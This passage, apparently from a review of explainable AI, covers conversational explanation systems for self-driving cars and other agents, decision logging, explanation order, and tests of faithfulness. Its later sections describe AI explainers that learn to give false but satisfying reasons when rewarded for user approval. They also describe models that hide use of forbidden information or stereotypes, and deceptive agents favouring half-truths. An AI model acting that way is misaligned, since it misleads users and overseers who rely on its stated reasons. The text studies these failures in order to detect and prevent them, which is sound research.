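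This is a good way to choose an explanation when the car knows what the person believes. However, Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the person's full model in the same format as its own, and that the person can plan as well as the robot. Neither assumption is realistic for a bystander. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that later researchers developed explanations that work for several possible user models at once. It also describes studies with map displays in which people understood explanations based on model reconciliation and considered them necessary.

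Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, avoid the need for a full user model by looking for the mistaken assumption in the question itself. Their robot arm is mounted on a wheelchair. When the user asks why it can't do something, a language model matches the words to the robot's records and makes these checks in order:

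1. Does the robot know this type of object?
2. Can it already do what the user wants?
3. Does it currently see such an object?
4. Is a necessary condition missing, such as having grasped a bottle before pouring?

If the robot knows and sees the object but has no record of the action as either possible or blocked, it explains that nobody has trained it to do that.

The user can also correct the robot. If the robot's model lists the microwave as closed and the user replies that it is open, the robot updates the model. This makes sense when the user is looking at the microwave. But after a near miss, the car should store the passenger's objection next to the log without overwriting the log, because investigators will need to know what the car's model contained at the time.

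### When people read too much into an explanation

A person can understand everything in an explanation and still draw a conclusion it doesn't support. An explanation's explanatory scope is the set of conclusions it can validly support. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studies what happens when people draw conclusions outside this scope.

The study began with interviews of nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One applicant had scored 31 and needed 50. The participants saw three explanations, one at a time: a SHAP chart of each feature's contribution, a counterfactual explanation and ICE curves. For each explanation, they had to say which features mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could change to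 reach 50. No single explanation gave enough information to answer all four questions.

The participants generally understood what each explanation showed directly. When an explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, they usually didn't notice and made assumptions instead. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its ICE curve. A steep curve shows that changing the feature would change the score a lot, but it doesn't show how much the feature's current value contributed to the score. Seven of the nine also assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important ones.

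Extra explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers put all three explanations on one screen, which together contained every answer. One participant had wrongly inferred importance from the ICE curves and thought the SHAP chart confirmed this. Another found the SHAP chart confusing and kept using the curves for everything. The participants then talked to a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question. One read the correct information about importance but still believed that the features in the counterfactual explanation had to be important. Nine interviews are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are, but they clearly illustrate how a mistake can persist after someone sees the right answer.

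The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that deals with the mistaken inference as well as the question. It works in four steps:

1. Identify what the person wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer it.
3. If not, explain why not.
4. Show an explanation that can answer it, and explain why this one is suitable.

For these checks, the chatbot uses a written description of what each explanation method is for, how it works and what it can't show. A language model interprets the question and chooses the method, while ordinary software calculates the result. In a sample of 100 questions, the language model chose the right method 83 times.

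Xuan and colleagues tested this on 316 people. Half saw SHAP charts and half saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group had no chatbot, another had a chatbot that stopped after explaining the limits, and a third had the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants, without using the chatbot. For six of these questions, the correct choice was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of these six that people got right.

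| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits only | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Compared with no chatbot, the full Navigator raised the score by 37 percentage points for SHAP charts and 44 for ICE curves. It also beat the limits-only version by 16 and 26 points, respectively. All four differences were statistically significant. The Navigator also improved people's answers to the other four questions by about 13 points, so they didn't simply learn to choose "cannot tell" more often. The paper's overall scores for SHAP charts don't quite match its separate scores for the two kinds of question, but the overall gain is about 27 points either way.

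Comparing the chatbot groups with the group that had no chatbot probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers told both chatbot groups to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and suggested questions to ask. These groups also spent about five or six minutes longer on the study. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since both groups had the same instructions and took about the same time. The experiment had no group with a chatbot that only supplied another explanation, so the evidence that another explanation is not enough comes from the nine interviews. Even with the full Navigator, people missed more than a third of the unsupported conclusions.

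The method would also help an engineer who subtracts motion's Shapley value from the car's detection score to predict the score without motion. The system should first explain why the subtraction doesn't work, and then give the detector's score with motion hidden. If it only reported the correct score, the engineer would be left with two numbers that seem to conflict.

### Does the highest level belong first?

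Dazeley and colleagues offer no experiment to support starting at the highest level, and research on the order of explanations gives mixed results.

*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the order of an explanation matters. In its experiment, 122 people wrote how they interpreted four everyday situations, such as choosing a mobile phone plan. Software estimated what kinds of information each person emphasised, such as price or travel. Participants later read recommendations for films and other events, each with the same six sentences of explanation in one of four orders. After the text disappeared, they answered two questions about it.

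| How the sentences were ordered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| By the reader's own past emphasis | 86.5% |
| By a language model that knew the reader's past emphasis | 73.0% |
| By another person's past emphasis | 66.0% |
| By the average emphasis of the other participants | 63.9% |

The order had no reliable effect on whether people accepted the recommendation. The questions partly tested memory, and a list of facts about a concert is very different from an explanation of a car's goals. Still, the average order did no better than a stranger's order, which suggests that one fixed order may not suit everyone.

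Other experiments found that order had little effect. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two studies with 713 people in total, in which the order of an AI system's outputs had only small effects on the quality of people's feedback. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people scored about the same on each type of explanation regardless of the order in which they saw the explanations. Starting with a description of the model's structure did not consistently help them understand the rest.

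*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) comes a little closer to comparing levels, because some of its explanations were about a message's content and others were social. Putting one kind above the other on the screen made no significant difference to whether people changed their decisions. But people could see both kinds at once and read them in any order, which they can't do in a conversation.

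*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) describes people rearranging slides that explained a model. Most left the slides from Anchors, a method that summarises a prediction as a short rule, at the end as a conclusion. This suggests that people prefer to finish with the summary, but it doesn't show that this order is easier to understand.

None of these experiments compares moving down the levels with moving up them. Starting at the top is a reasonable default when the car has no information about the listener, but the car should abandon it as soon as a question shows what the person wants. Its first answer should also not mislead someone who hears nothing else.

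### What silence can hide

The loop relies on the system recognising when a person is satisfied, but people also stop asking questions when they are tired, embarrassed or wrongly convinced that they understand. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a fictional 72-year-old, Margaret, whose health app advises her to discuss something with her doctor. When she asks why, it lists her fatigue reports, average blood pressure and medication score. She reads this twice, asks nothing more and never raises the matter with her doctor. Because her questions stopped, the app could count the conversation as a success.

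False confidence is harder to detect because the person may sincerely report that they understand. People often overestimate how well they can explain how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, the Navigator made people much better at recognising unsupported conclusions, but they did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. Those without it apparently found the explanations about as easy, despite making many more mistakes. In Munduku and Negre's study, however, people who read the sentences in the order based on their own past emphasis were more likely to feel that they understood, and they also answered more questions correctly. A person's feeling that they understand is therefore some evidence that they do, but it is poor evidence that they have noticed an explanation's limits.

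A better check is to ask the person to use the explanation. Research on formal dialogue includes examination dialogues, in which one side questions the other to test their knowledge. The car could ask the passenger, "Would I have slowed down if the person had not looked towards me?" Someone who answers no has missed an important part of the explanation. Asking such questions after every answer would irritate people, so designers should save them for cases where a misunderstanding could hurt someone, such as when a safety operator has to decide whether to trust the car at the next junction.

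The system should also record how each conversation ended. It can observe that a passenger stopped asking questions, but it can only guess that the passenger understood unless the passenger has shown it. If designers train a system to make people stop asking questions quickly, they may reward it for wearing people out or pleasing them.

### Timing, tone and repair

Mathur and Desai go further and argue that timing, tone and repair are part of an explanation rather than just ways of delivering it. Repair means noticing that an explanation has failed and trying another approach. In another of their scenarios, a student called Kimi gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time. She has misunderstood which term to isolate first, so repeating the steps doesn't help. A good human tutor would ask her what she thought had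 gone wrong.

Their argument is based on scenarios, not an experiment. Munduku and Negre's results give it some indirect support, because reordering the same sentences changed how much people understood or remembered. There is less reason to be confident about tone. A warmer voice might have helped Margaret, but simpler wording or an offer to send the figures to her doctor might have helped more.

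The person with the bicycle has only a moment before the car passes, so a signal that it won't stop would be more useful than an explanation of its beliefs. The passenger has more time but may be frightened, so the car could give one sentence straight away and the details later. If the passenger asks the same question again, the car should find out what was unclear before it answers, because a lower-level explanation won't help someone who misunderstood a word.

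A well-timed and friendly explanation can still be false. Mathur and Desai recognise this in a third scenario, where a travel assistant tells a man called David that it chose a destination because he was travelling with a child and liked the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether his preferences affected the choice or whether the assistant added them to the explanation afterwards. To find out, someone would have to remove those preferences from the conversation and see whether the assistant still recommends the same place. Asking David whether he understood would not settle this, since he could repeat a false explanation perfectly.

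## Building the integrated system, and how far existing ones go

David's travel assistant could show that his preferences affected its choice only if its developers had given it a record of that choice and a way to rerun it. A language model does not come with these, even if it can hold a good conversation, so most of the work in building a broad explainer is connecting the conversation to the parts of the system that made the decision.

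### From question to answer

Suppose the person with the bicycle asks the car, "Why didn't you slow down when I came towards you?" The explainer needs six parts to answer.

1. A parser turns the words into a request that software can run. This one is a "why not" question about the car's speed at a particular time.
2. A router chooses a tool that can answer it. The question is about how the car responded to a person, so the causal model of the whole decision suits it better than an attribution for the detector.
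3. The explanation tool does the calculation. It finds, among other things, that the car would have slowed down without the look.
4. A shared record of the decision gives every tool the same facts, such as the belief of 0.9 and the safety weight of 1.
5. A text generator puts the result into words: "You looked towards me, so I expected you to wait."
6. A conversation memory stores the exchange, so that the parser can make sense of "And if I hadn't?"

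*Conversational XAI*, by Garofalo, Fantini and colleagues, defines such systems a little differently, as a combination of a dialogue system, the model to explain, one or more explainers, routines for common questions, measures of an explanation's reliability, and the training data if developers still have it. The reliability measures are a good addition, since users would see one with every explanation. But the definition doesn't include a record of individual decisions. A classifier doesn't need one if engineers can run it again on the same input, but a self-driving car does, because the street will have changed by the time anyone asks for an explanation.

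The router chooses an explanation technique for each question. Ordinary explanation software leaves that choice to the user, who has to know that "What would change the result?" calls for a counterfactual and not a heat map. In *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, Vlases and Morrison (2026) define the selection problem as a person picking a technique that would not resolve their uncertainty. They propose that a language model should choose instead, and sketch one that sends questions about medical images to four explanation agents. They have not tested it with users. The router also receives only the words of the question, and two people can ask the same question for different reasons, such as to change the result or to learn how the model works.

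### What to log before it is gone

Engineers can compute attributions and counterfactuals when someone asks for them, as long as they can reconstruct the situation. Some of the data they need exists only while the car is making its decision, so the car has to save it then.

To find out what produced a detection score, engineers need the sensor data the detector received and the exact version of each model and setting. If an update raises the safety weight to 2, the car will slow down when the encounter is rerun, and any explanation of the rerun will describe a decision the car never made. If the software uses random numbers, for example to simulate what other people might do, the log should include the seed that generated them.

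The log also needs to record when each belief formed, because a look that reached the software after it had chosen to continue can't have been the reason for that choice. The log should distinguish a fact that was false from one the software never evaluated, since a missing entry for right of way could mean either. It should also keep the explanations the car gave, so that investigators can compare them with the rest of the record. Saving everything would mean storing many pictures of strangers' faces. A reasonable compromise is to overwrite the raw sensor data after a short time unless something unusual happens or someone asks a question.

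For an agent built on a language model, the equivalent is the full prompt, including any notes from its memory file, along with the model version and the result of every tool call, since a web page the agent read may later change. *From Features to Actions* (2026) proposes a "Minimal Explanation Packet" that keeps an explanation together with its context and evidence for checking it. For an agent, the packet includes tool calls and snapshots of its state.

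*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a further step between the log and the explanation. Its software first turns the log into a structured report that compares the knowledge available to the agent with what it found out while acting. Developers can check this report before a user sees any text. On two benchmarks with three agent designs, the reports matched the logs much better than reports from a language model that was simply prompted to write them. They are therefore a sound basis for an explanation, but even a report that matches the log may not show which of the agent's many notes affected its action.

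### Three designs and how they go wrong

Developers have three main ways of connecting the language to the tools.

| Design | What developers supply | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grammar and templates | A grammar, many example questions and a template for each kind of answer | A correct answer to a question that nobody asked |
| Language model that calls explanation tools | A description of each tool, plus the cost of running the model for every question | The wrong tool, or a bad result in fluent language |
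| Language model that writes the explanation itself | A prompt | A plausible reason that had no effect on the decision |

The last design needs the fewest resources and is the least trustworthy. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested language models as explainers of credit-risk models. When given the real attributions, the language models could preserve the ranking of the features, which is largely copying. Without them, their rankings only partly matched the credit models' attributions. A language model has learned what usually matters to lenders, so it can name sensible factors without any information about the model it is supposed to explain.

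Giving the language model tools does not necessarily solve this. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) compared designs for explaining agents that had learned to play a survival game with different preferences, such as seeking diamonds or avoiding fights. A language model derived five predictions from each explanation about what the agent would do if the situation changed, and software then ran the agent to check them.

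| Explainer | Share of predictions that came true |
|---|---|
| Dashboard of explanation tools | 0.20 |
| Plain language model | 0.14 |
| Tool-calling agents (two versions) | 0.17 and 0.18 |
| FAX, which tests its claims first | 0.46 |

The plain language model and both tool-calling agents scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for fluency and for relevance, while the dashboard scored 0.26 and 0.40. Users would probably have much preferred the tool-calling agents' answers to the dashboard's, although the agents' answers predicted behaviour no better. FAX, the researchers' own system, breaks a draft explanation into claims and tests them on the game-playing agent before it answers. FAX's score of 0.46 is useful for comparing it with other designs, but it doesn't mean that 46% of its statements were true, because each explanation led to its own set of tests.

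### From separate modules to tool calling

Neerincx and colleagues made an early attempt at integration in 2018. Their framework explains perception and cognition separately. For perception, it estimates how far to trust a prediction from the model's record on similar past cases, and identifies the foil for a contrastive explanation. For cognition, it selects from a BDI agent's beliefs, goals and simulated emotions. Ontologies are meant to give the two parts a common vocabulary. The team applied the parts to different problems, including a ship that holds its position automatically and a diabetes assistant for children, so the early results provide little evidence of how well the parts work together. In 2021, Dazeley and colleagues singled out the framework as similar to their own proposal, but noted that it covers only the two lowest levels.

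Later work put more effort into the conversation. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that answers questions about classifiers trained on tables of data. A small language model translates each question into a command in a fixed grammar, software runs the command, and templates turn the result into text. For each new dataset, TalkToModel generates 20,000 to 40,000 training examples for the translator by filling in the blanks of prepared questions. Some commands refer to earlier turns, so a user can ask "What if they were twenty years older?" without repeating who "they" are.

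The best translator produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of questions about diabetes, 66.4% about reoffending and 63.5% about credit. For questions that combined operations in ways absent from its training data, the figure fell to between 24% and 51%. The system prevents crashes by blocking any command that breaks the grammar. A wrong command therefore usually still runs, and the user gets an accurate number for the wrong group of patients. However, exact matching is a strict test, and in a trial with users the conversation broke down on only six of more than 1,000 messages.

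TalkToModel also has a way of choosing between LIME and SHAP. It adds random noise to the features that each method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction moves:

$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\bigr|$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input, $\epsilon_n$ is the noise, and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that limits the noise to the chosen features. For each method, the system adds up the scores for the top feature, the top two and so on, then uses the method with the highest total. If two methods score nearly the same, it chooses the one with the more stable ranking. This is a sensible way to pick the better of two attributions, but both may be poor, and the user never learns that they differed.

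Shen, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *ConvXAI*, a similar pipeline for people revising scientific abstracts. One model labels what each sentence does, such as giving background, and another scores its style. A classifier sorts users' questions into ten types, each with its own explainer, and templates produce most of the answers. People found the full menu of explanations in an early version overwhelming, so the later version starts with a summary and suggests what to ask next. The system also handles foils well. If it has advised changing a sentence's label to "background" and the user asks how to change the label, it assumes that "background" is the label they want.

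By 2026, developers could replace most of this machinery with a language model that calls functions. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains forecasts of a building's electricity use. The language model receives the user's question, the conversation so far and descriptions of 20 functions, including SHAP, counterfactual search and what-if simulations. It replies with the functions to run and a sentence about what it will do, which lets the user notice a misunderstanding. The functions run on the developers' own server, so the building's data can stay there.

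With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Assistant chose exactly the right functions and settings for 94% of 100 test questions. Krjutškov and colleagues compare this with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but that was the best of TalkToModel's three results, and it came from different questions about different data. The Assistant's score also depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3, it scored between 74% and 79%, about the same as TalkToModel's best.

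The trial of the Assistant involved only three energy specialists. Each answered five questions with a conventional dashboard and then five with the Assistant. They got 93% right with the dashboard and 100% with the Assistant, a difference of one answer out of 15. All three preferred the Assistant, but they had already practised on the dashboard, so the trial shows little more than that specialists can use the system.

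*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it kept TalkToModel's explanation tools and replaced only the conversational layer, using an ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model with 11 function descriptions. In a trial with 30 people, users completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns. SimXAI picked the right function for 86% of 462 standalone questions. It scored 88% to 96% on questions that came up during conversations, though each of those tests had 40 questions or fewer. In 6% to 9% of answers, the text did not faithfully preserve the tool's result. Templates largely avoid this fault, so the main drawback of replacing them with a language model is less faithful answers.

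### Combining agents and tools in 2026

Several other recent systems divide the work among language-model agents. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses them to explain why a planner can't achieve everything a user wants. For example, a parent can't both cook dinner and take the children to their match. A conventional algorithm finds the smallest sets of goals that conflict, and language models translate the question and the answer between the user and the algorithm. The parent can then find out which goal to drop to make room for another.

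In a sample of 100 questions, the agents identified both the type of question and its topic correctly 91% of the time. Some errors were needless requests for clarification. In others, the router treated a new question as a follow-up and passed it to the agent that writes the answers, with no new calculation. This second error is worse because the language model then makes up its own explanation for that turn, and the user can't tell. In a trial with 131 people, those who used the language models reached plans worth 20.8 points on average, compared with 20.5 for those who chose from fixed questions and read template answers. The difference was not statistically significant.

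XstrAI, the system in *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), writes separate explanations for clinicians, patients and data scientists. Each explanation draws on the same fixed card, which holds the prediction and its attributions. One agent plans the explanation, another writes it and a third checks it against the evidence. The card is a simple version of the shared record and a good safeguard against giving patients and doctors conflicting explanations.

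*A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) combines keywords, LIME and SHAP to explain why software classed a document as sensitive. A small language model then writes up the evidence. Each explanation requires running the classifier hundreds of times, so the researchers demonstrated the method on only ten documents. They present the results as diagnostic aids, not as a causal account.

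### Which levels do these systems cover?

The table counts a level only if the system has a tool or record that can supply evidence for it, because a language model can write a sentence at any of the five levels even without evidence. The marks in the first row follow Dazeley and colleagues, and the rest are judgements based on the published designs.

| System | Reactive | Disposition | Social | Cultural | Meta |
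|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neerincx and colleagues' framework (2018) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| TalkToModel (2022) | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| ConvXAI (2023) | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| CEMA (2023) | Partly | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| TalkToAgent (2025) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Fouilhé and colleagues' planner (2026) | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| FAX (2026) | Yes | Partly | – | – | Partly |
| XstrAI (2026) | Yes | – | – | – | Partly |
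| Explanation Navigator (2026) | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Explainability Assistant (2026) | Yes | – | – | – | Partly |
| SimXAI (2026) | Yes | – | – | – | – |

CEMA is rated "partly" twice because it shows how other vehicles' movements affected a car's choice, but not how the car's sensors interpreted those movements or what would have happened if its beliefs about the drivers had been different. FAX can test what a game-playing agent does in a changed situation, but it has to infer the agent's goals from the results. The Explanation Navigator is rated "yes" at the meta level because it tells users why it chose one explanation over another.

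None of these 11 systems covers all five levels. Ten offer at least some reactive explanation, one partly reaches the social level, and none reaches the cultural level. Dazeley and colleagues found in 2021 that most explanation research was at the lowest level, and the newer systems have mostly improved how users can converse about explanations at that level.

An empty cell isn't always a failing. A diabetes classifier, for example, has no changing goals or social expectations to explain. Attribution and counterfactual search are also easy to reuse, since they work on almost any model that engineers can query, while many systems have no actor model. But using several tools doesn't make an explainer broad. The document classifier's explainer uses three methods but stays at one level, because all three describe the same link between input and output. Even TalkToAgent, CEMA and the Explanation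 Navigator combined could not tell the person with the bicycle how their expectations had affected the car.

### What language models made cheap

SimXAI shows how much less work it now takes to add conversation to an explanation system. TalkToModel needed a grammar and tens of thousands of training examples for each dataset, while SimXAI needs 11 short descriptions that work for many datasets. Language models also have general knowledge, so the programmer of a car's explainer no longer has to write down that people often look before they cross, or that a frightened passenger may want a short answer.

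They didn't provide access to the goals and beliefs of the system they explain. A developer could write a description of a function called "get what the person expected of me" in a minute, but the function would need an estimate of that expectation which affects the car's decisions, and most cars would have no such estimate. The function should then return "no such record", and the developer has to make sure that the language model reports it.

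A language model's general knowledge can even hide the problem. Kim and colleagues point out that on familiar datasets, such as those used to test TalkToModel, a language model may predict a classifier's output just by knowing the subject. A good score on a diabetes dataset can reflect knowledge of diabetes more than knowledge of the classifier. They gave their game-playing agents unusual preferences partly to prevent this.

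### When two tools give different causes

Suppose the passenger asks why the car kept its speed, and the router calls two tools. One is a simple model fitted to thousands of logged drives, and it ranks the nearby exit as the main cause. The other is the causal model of the decision, which gives the person's look, the right of way and the safety weight. A language model that receives both results might well merge them into "I kept my speed because my exit was close and the person looked towards me", which sounds plausible but wrongly names the exit as a cause.

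The explainer should first check that the tools analysed the same decision, with the same software version, and were used to answer the same question. This check resolves many conflicts. For example, LIME and SHAP gave different numbers for shape and motion, but both were correct by their own definitions. The tools differ here too, since one describes what usually happens over many drives and the other describes the single encounter the passenger asked about.

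The next step is to turn each cause into a prediction and rerun the logged decision. The car still continues when the exit is removed, and it slows down when the exit stays but the look is removed, so the exit was neither necessary nor sufficient for the car to continue. The fitted model probably included the exit because exits tend to be on roads without marked crossings, where the car usually has right of way.

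Similarly, when SHAP results conflict with a direct test of the agent, FAX gives priority to the test. It then keeps the claims that passed, removes or rewrites those that failed, and omits or hedges those that the tests could not settle.

The car could tell the passenger, "I kept my speed because the person looked towards me and I had right of way. My exit was close, but it made no difference." The second sentence is worth including if the passenger has mentioned the exit or can see it on the map. An engineer should also get both original results and the reruns, since the fitted model will probably repeat the mistake.

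A verifier that removes one cause at a time can also reject a true explanation if each of several causes was enough on its own, as when the more cautious car slowed down at the marked crossing. The verifier has to test removing causes together before it rejects any of them.

Sometimes a rerun is impossible, perhaps because the car has already overwritten its sensor data. If the system then chose the more fluent reason or averaged the two, it would hide the fault from the only people who might report it. The car should tell them, "My analyses disagree about whether the exit affected my speed, and I no longer have the data to check."

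## Checking that an explanation is true of the system

If the car still has its data, engineers can settle a disagreement between two tools by rerunning the decision. Most false explanations are never tested this way, because there is only one explanation and it sounds plausible. Dazeley and colleagues ask why anyone who can't trust an agent's decision should trust its explanation of it. They identify three dangers and propose the meta-explanation as a remedy.

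Judging explanations by how readily people accept them is risky. Developers who refine an explainer using users' ratings reward it for satisfying people, whether or not it describes the decision correctly.

An explanation can also be deliberately deceptive. A company's negotiating agent might need to hide its real objective from a customer, and it can often do this without lying. The computer scientist Chiaki Sakama and colleagues wrote maxims under which a dishonest agent should prefer withholding information to lying, and a half-truth to either. After the Tempe crash, "I was in the right lane for my turn" would have been a very effective half-truth. Agents can also learn to deceive without being designed to.

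The last danger is that a simplified explanation can leave out part of the reason. A passenger who heard only "I had right of way" would not know that the car relied on a glance.

### What a reward for satisfaction teaches

Suppose the car's explainer has two possible answers when a passenger asks why the car didn't slow down. The true one is "Slowing down would have been safer, but my settings favoured saving time." The false one is "Braking would have put you at risk from the car behind", although there was no car behind. Half of passengers press "satisfied" after the true answer, and 80% do after the false one. If each press earns a reward of 1, the explainer learns that the answers earn average rewards of 0.5 and 0.8, and soon gives the false one almost every time. This requires no intention to deceive, and the designers see satisfaction rise.

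The designers could check a share $c$ of the answers and deduct a penalty $k$ whenever the check flags a falsehood. If the check flags a share $d$ of false answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of true ones, the average rewards are

$$\text{true: } 0.5 - ckf \qquad\qquad \text{false: } 0.8 - ckd$$

The true answer earns more when $ck(d-f) > 0.3$. If $d$ is 0.8, $f$ is 0.1 and the penalty is 10, checking about 4.3% of answers is enough. But if the checker sees only the text and can't tell the two answers apart, $d$ equals $f$ and no penalty is large enough to make the true answer earn more.

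Something similar happens with real language models. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. A reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge, then picked the best of 16 responses to each problem. This raised accuracy from 75.2% with a single response to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

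The higher accuracy doesn't prove that the model cheated more, since the reward model also favours correct answers that the model reached without using the solution. When the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one, accuracy was 18.8 points lower without selection and 15.0 points lower with it. So the model was using the solution in both cases, but selection didn't increase the effect.

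In the other task, which gives clearer evidence, the model had to complete a sentence with a male or female pronoun without relying on stereotypes about the job mentioned. Naming the job instead of writing "person" raised the rate of stereotyped answers by 7.6 points without selection and by 20.9 points with it. The share of responses that acknowledged the job's influence rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

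To fix this, Ferreira and colleagues reran each question without the forbidden information and added to the reward model's input whether the answer had changed. This reduced misleading explanations in both tasks. In the car example, such a rerun would make $d$ larger than $f$.

### Does a meta-explanation escape the problem?

Dazeley and colleagues argue that a meta-explanation is truthful because it only describes how an explanation came about and has no connection to the agent's learning, memory or rewards. It may be hard to understand, so they would keep it outside the normal conversation, for people who want to look deeper.

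A tracing method can be wrong even if nobody rewards it for pleasing people. For example, guided backpropagation produced heat maps that hardly depended on what the network had learned. An explanation can also be false when its trace is accurate. If an engineer connected the explainer to the log of a different encounter from the same morning, the trace would correctly list the tool, its input and its result, but the explanation would be false of the encounter the passenger asked about. The trace would still help the engineer find the mistake.

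The argument is weakest when a language model describes its own process. If a passenger asks the car's language model how it chose an explanation, the reply comes from the same weights that produced the explanation. Developers may have trained those weights on what people like to read, so the reply can sound technical without describing the process accurately.

If people need a meta-explanation before they can trust an explanation, they also seem to need another one before they can trust the meta-explanation, and so on. Engineers can stop this regress by rerunning the system with a changed input. If they remove the look and the car slows down, they don't have to rely on the car's own explanation. A rerun can fail too, for example because of a faulty simulator, but it is unlikely to fail in the same way as the explainer.

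The argument still supports a good design rule: a fixed procedure that is not rewarded for its effect on readers should record how each explanation was produced. This makes it easier to catch an explainer that has learned to please its readers, and it lets people recover what a short answer left out. It does little against deliberate deception, because a company that wants to deceive people also controls the record. Dazeley and colleagues concede that such companies are unlikely to provide meta-explanations, and they are not confident that governments will require it. Outside investigators therefore need access to the system or a copy they can run.

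### Changing the cited cause

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the cause it cites and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a car might give the explanation "I continued because the person looked at me." Engineers already know that the car slows down without the look. But the explanation also suggests that the car recognised the look, and that it continued because the look made it expect the person to wait. Engineers can test these claims with further changes.

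| Change | Result if the explanation is true | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the look from the record | The car slows down | The look made no difference, or something else was enough without it |
| Remove the look but hold the belief at 0.9 | The car continues | The look affects the decision by some route other than the belief |
| Edit the camera images so that the person faces away | The car slows down | The "look" signal responds to something other than looking |
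| Edit the colour of the person's coat | The car continues | The decision depends on the coat, or on traces left by the editing |

Holding the car's belief fixed makes it possible to tell whether the explanation "I continued because you looked, so I expected you to wait" is true or the car has only learned a reflex to visible faces. Changing the coat is a control, because if the car slows down after any edit, its slowing down when the head is turned is not evidence for the explanation.

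### Predicting new cases

An explanation can pass all four tests and still mislead people. Someone who hears "I continued because the person looked at me" may well expect the car to continue whenever someone looks at it, but at a marked crossing the car slows down even if someone looks. Adding "and I had right of way" corrects that prediction.

This suggests a second test, whether an explanation helps people predict what the system will do in similar cases. It can't replace the first test, because an explanation such as "I keep my speed near exits" might predict the car's behaviour quite well even though exits have no effect on its speed.

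Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the prediction test to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from the same real datasets and differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd inputs that random edits produce. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

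$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG (normalised simulatability gain) is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations deliver. A rise from 80% to 86%, for example, gives a score of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Random variation in a model's answers makes a perfect score impossible, but it doesn't account for most of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, while a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%.

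Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The stated principle can't have decided both cases, but a reader who saw only the first explanation couldn't have known that.

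Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. They may therefore do little to help people understand how a car weighs people's safety.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, which suggests some self-knowledge. But the substitutes scored between 28% and 33%, so most of the benefit came from reading a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

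### Comparing the account with internal evidence

A third test compares an explanation with evidence from inside the system. This is easy for the car because its parts are separate. The log should show that the car registered the look and raised its belief to 0.9 before it chose to continue. For a single large network, engineers need attributions or readings of activations, which are sometimes wrong too.

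Belouadah and colleagues ran this kind of test by scoring explanations for agreement with an agent's feature attributions. A language model's scores closely matched people's, with a rank correlation of 0.88, so the test is easy to repeat. Their method of refining explanations also gave extra points for fluency. That is reasonable if fluency only decides between equally accurate drafts, but a large enough bonus would bring back the incentive to please readers.

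### Do reasoning models mention the hints they use?

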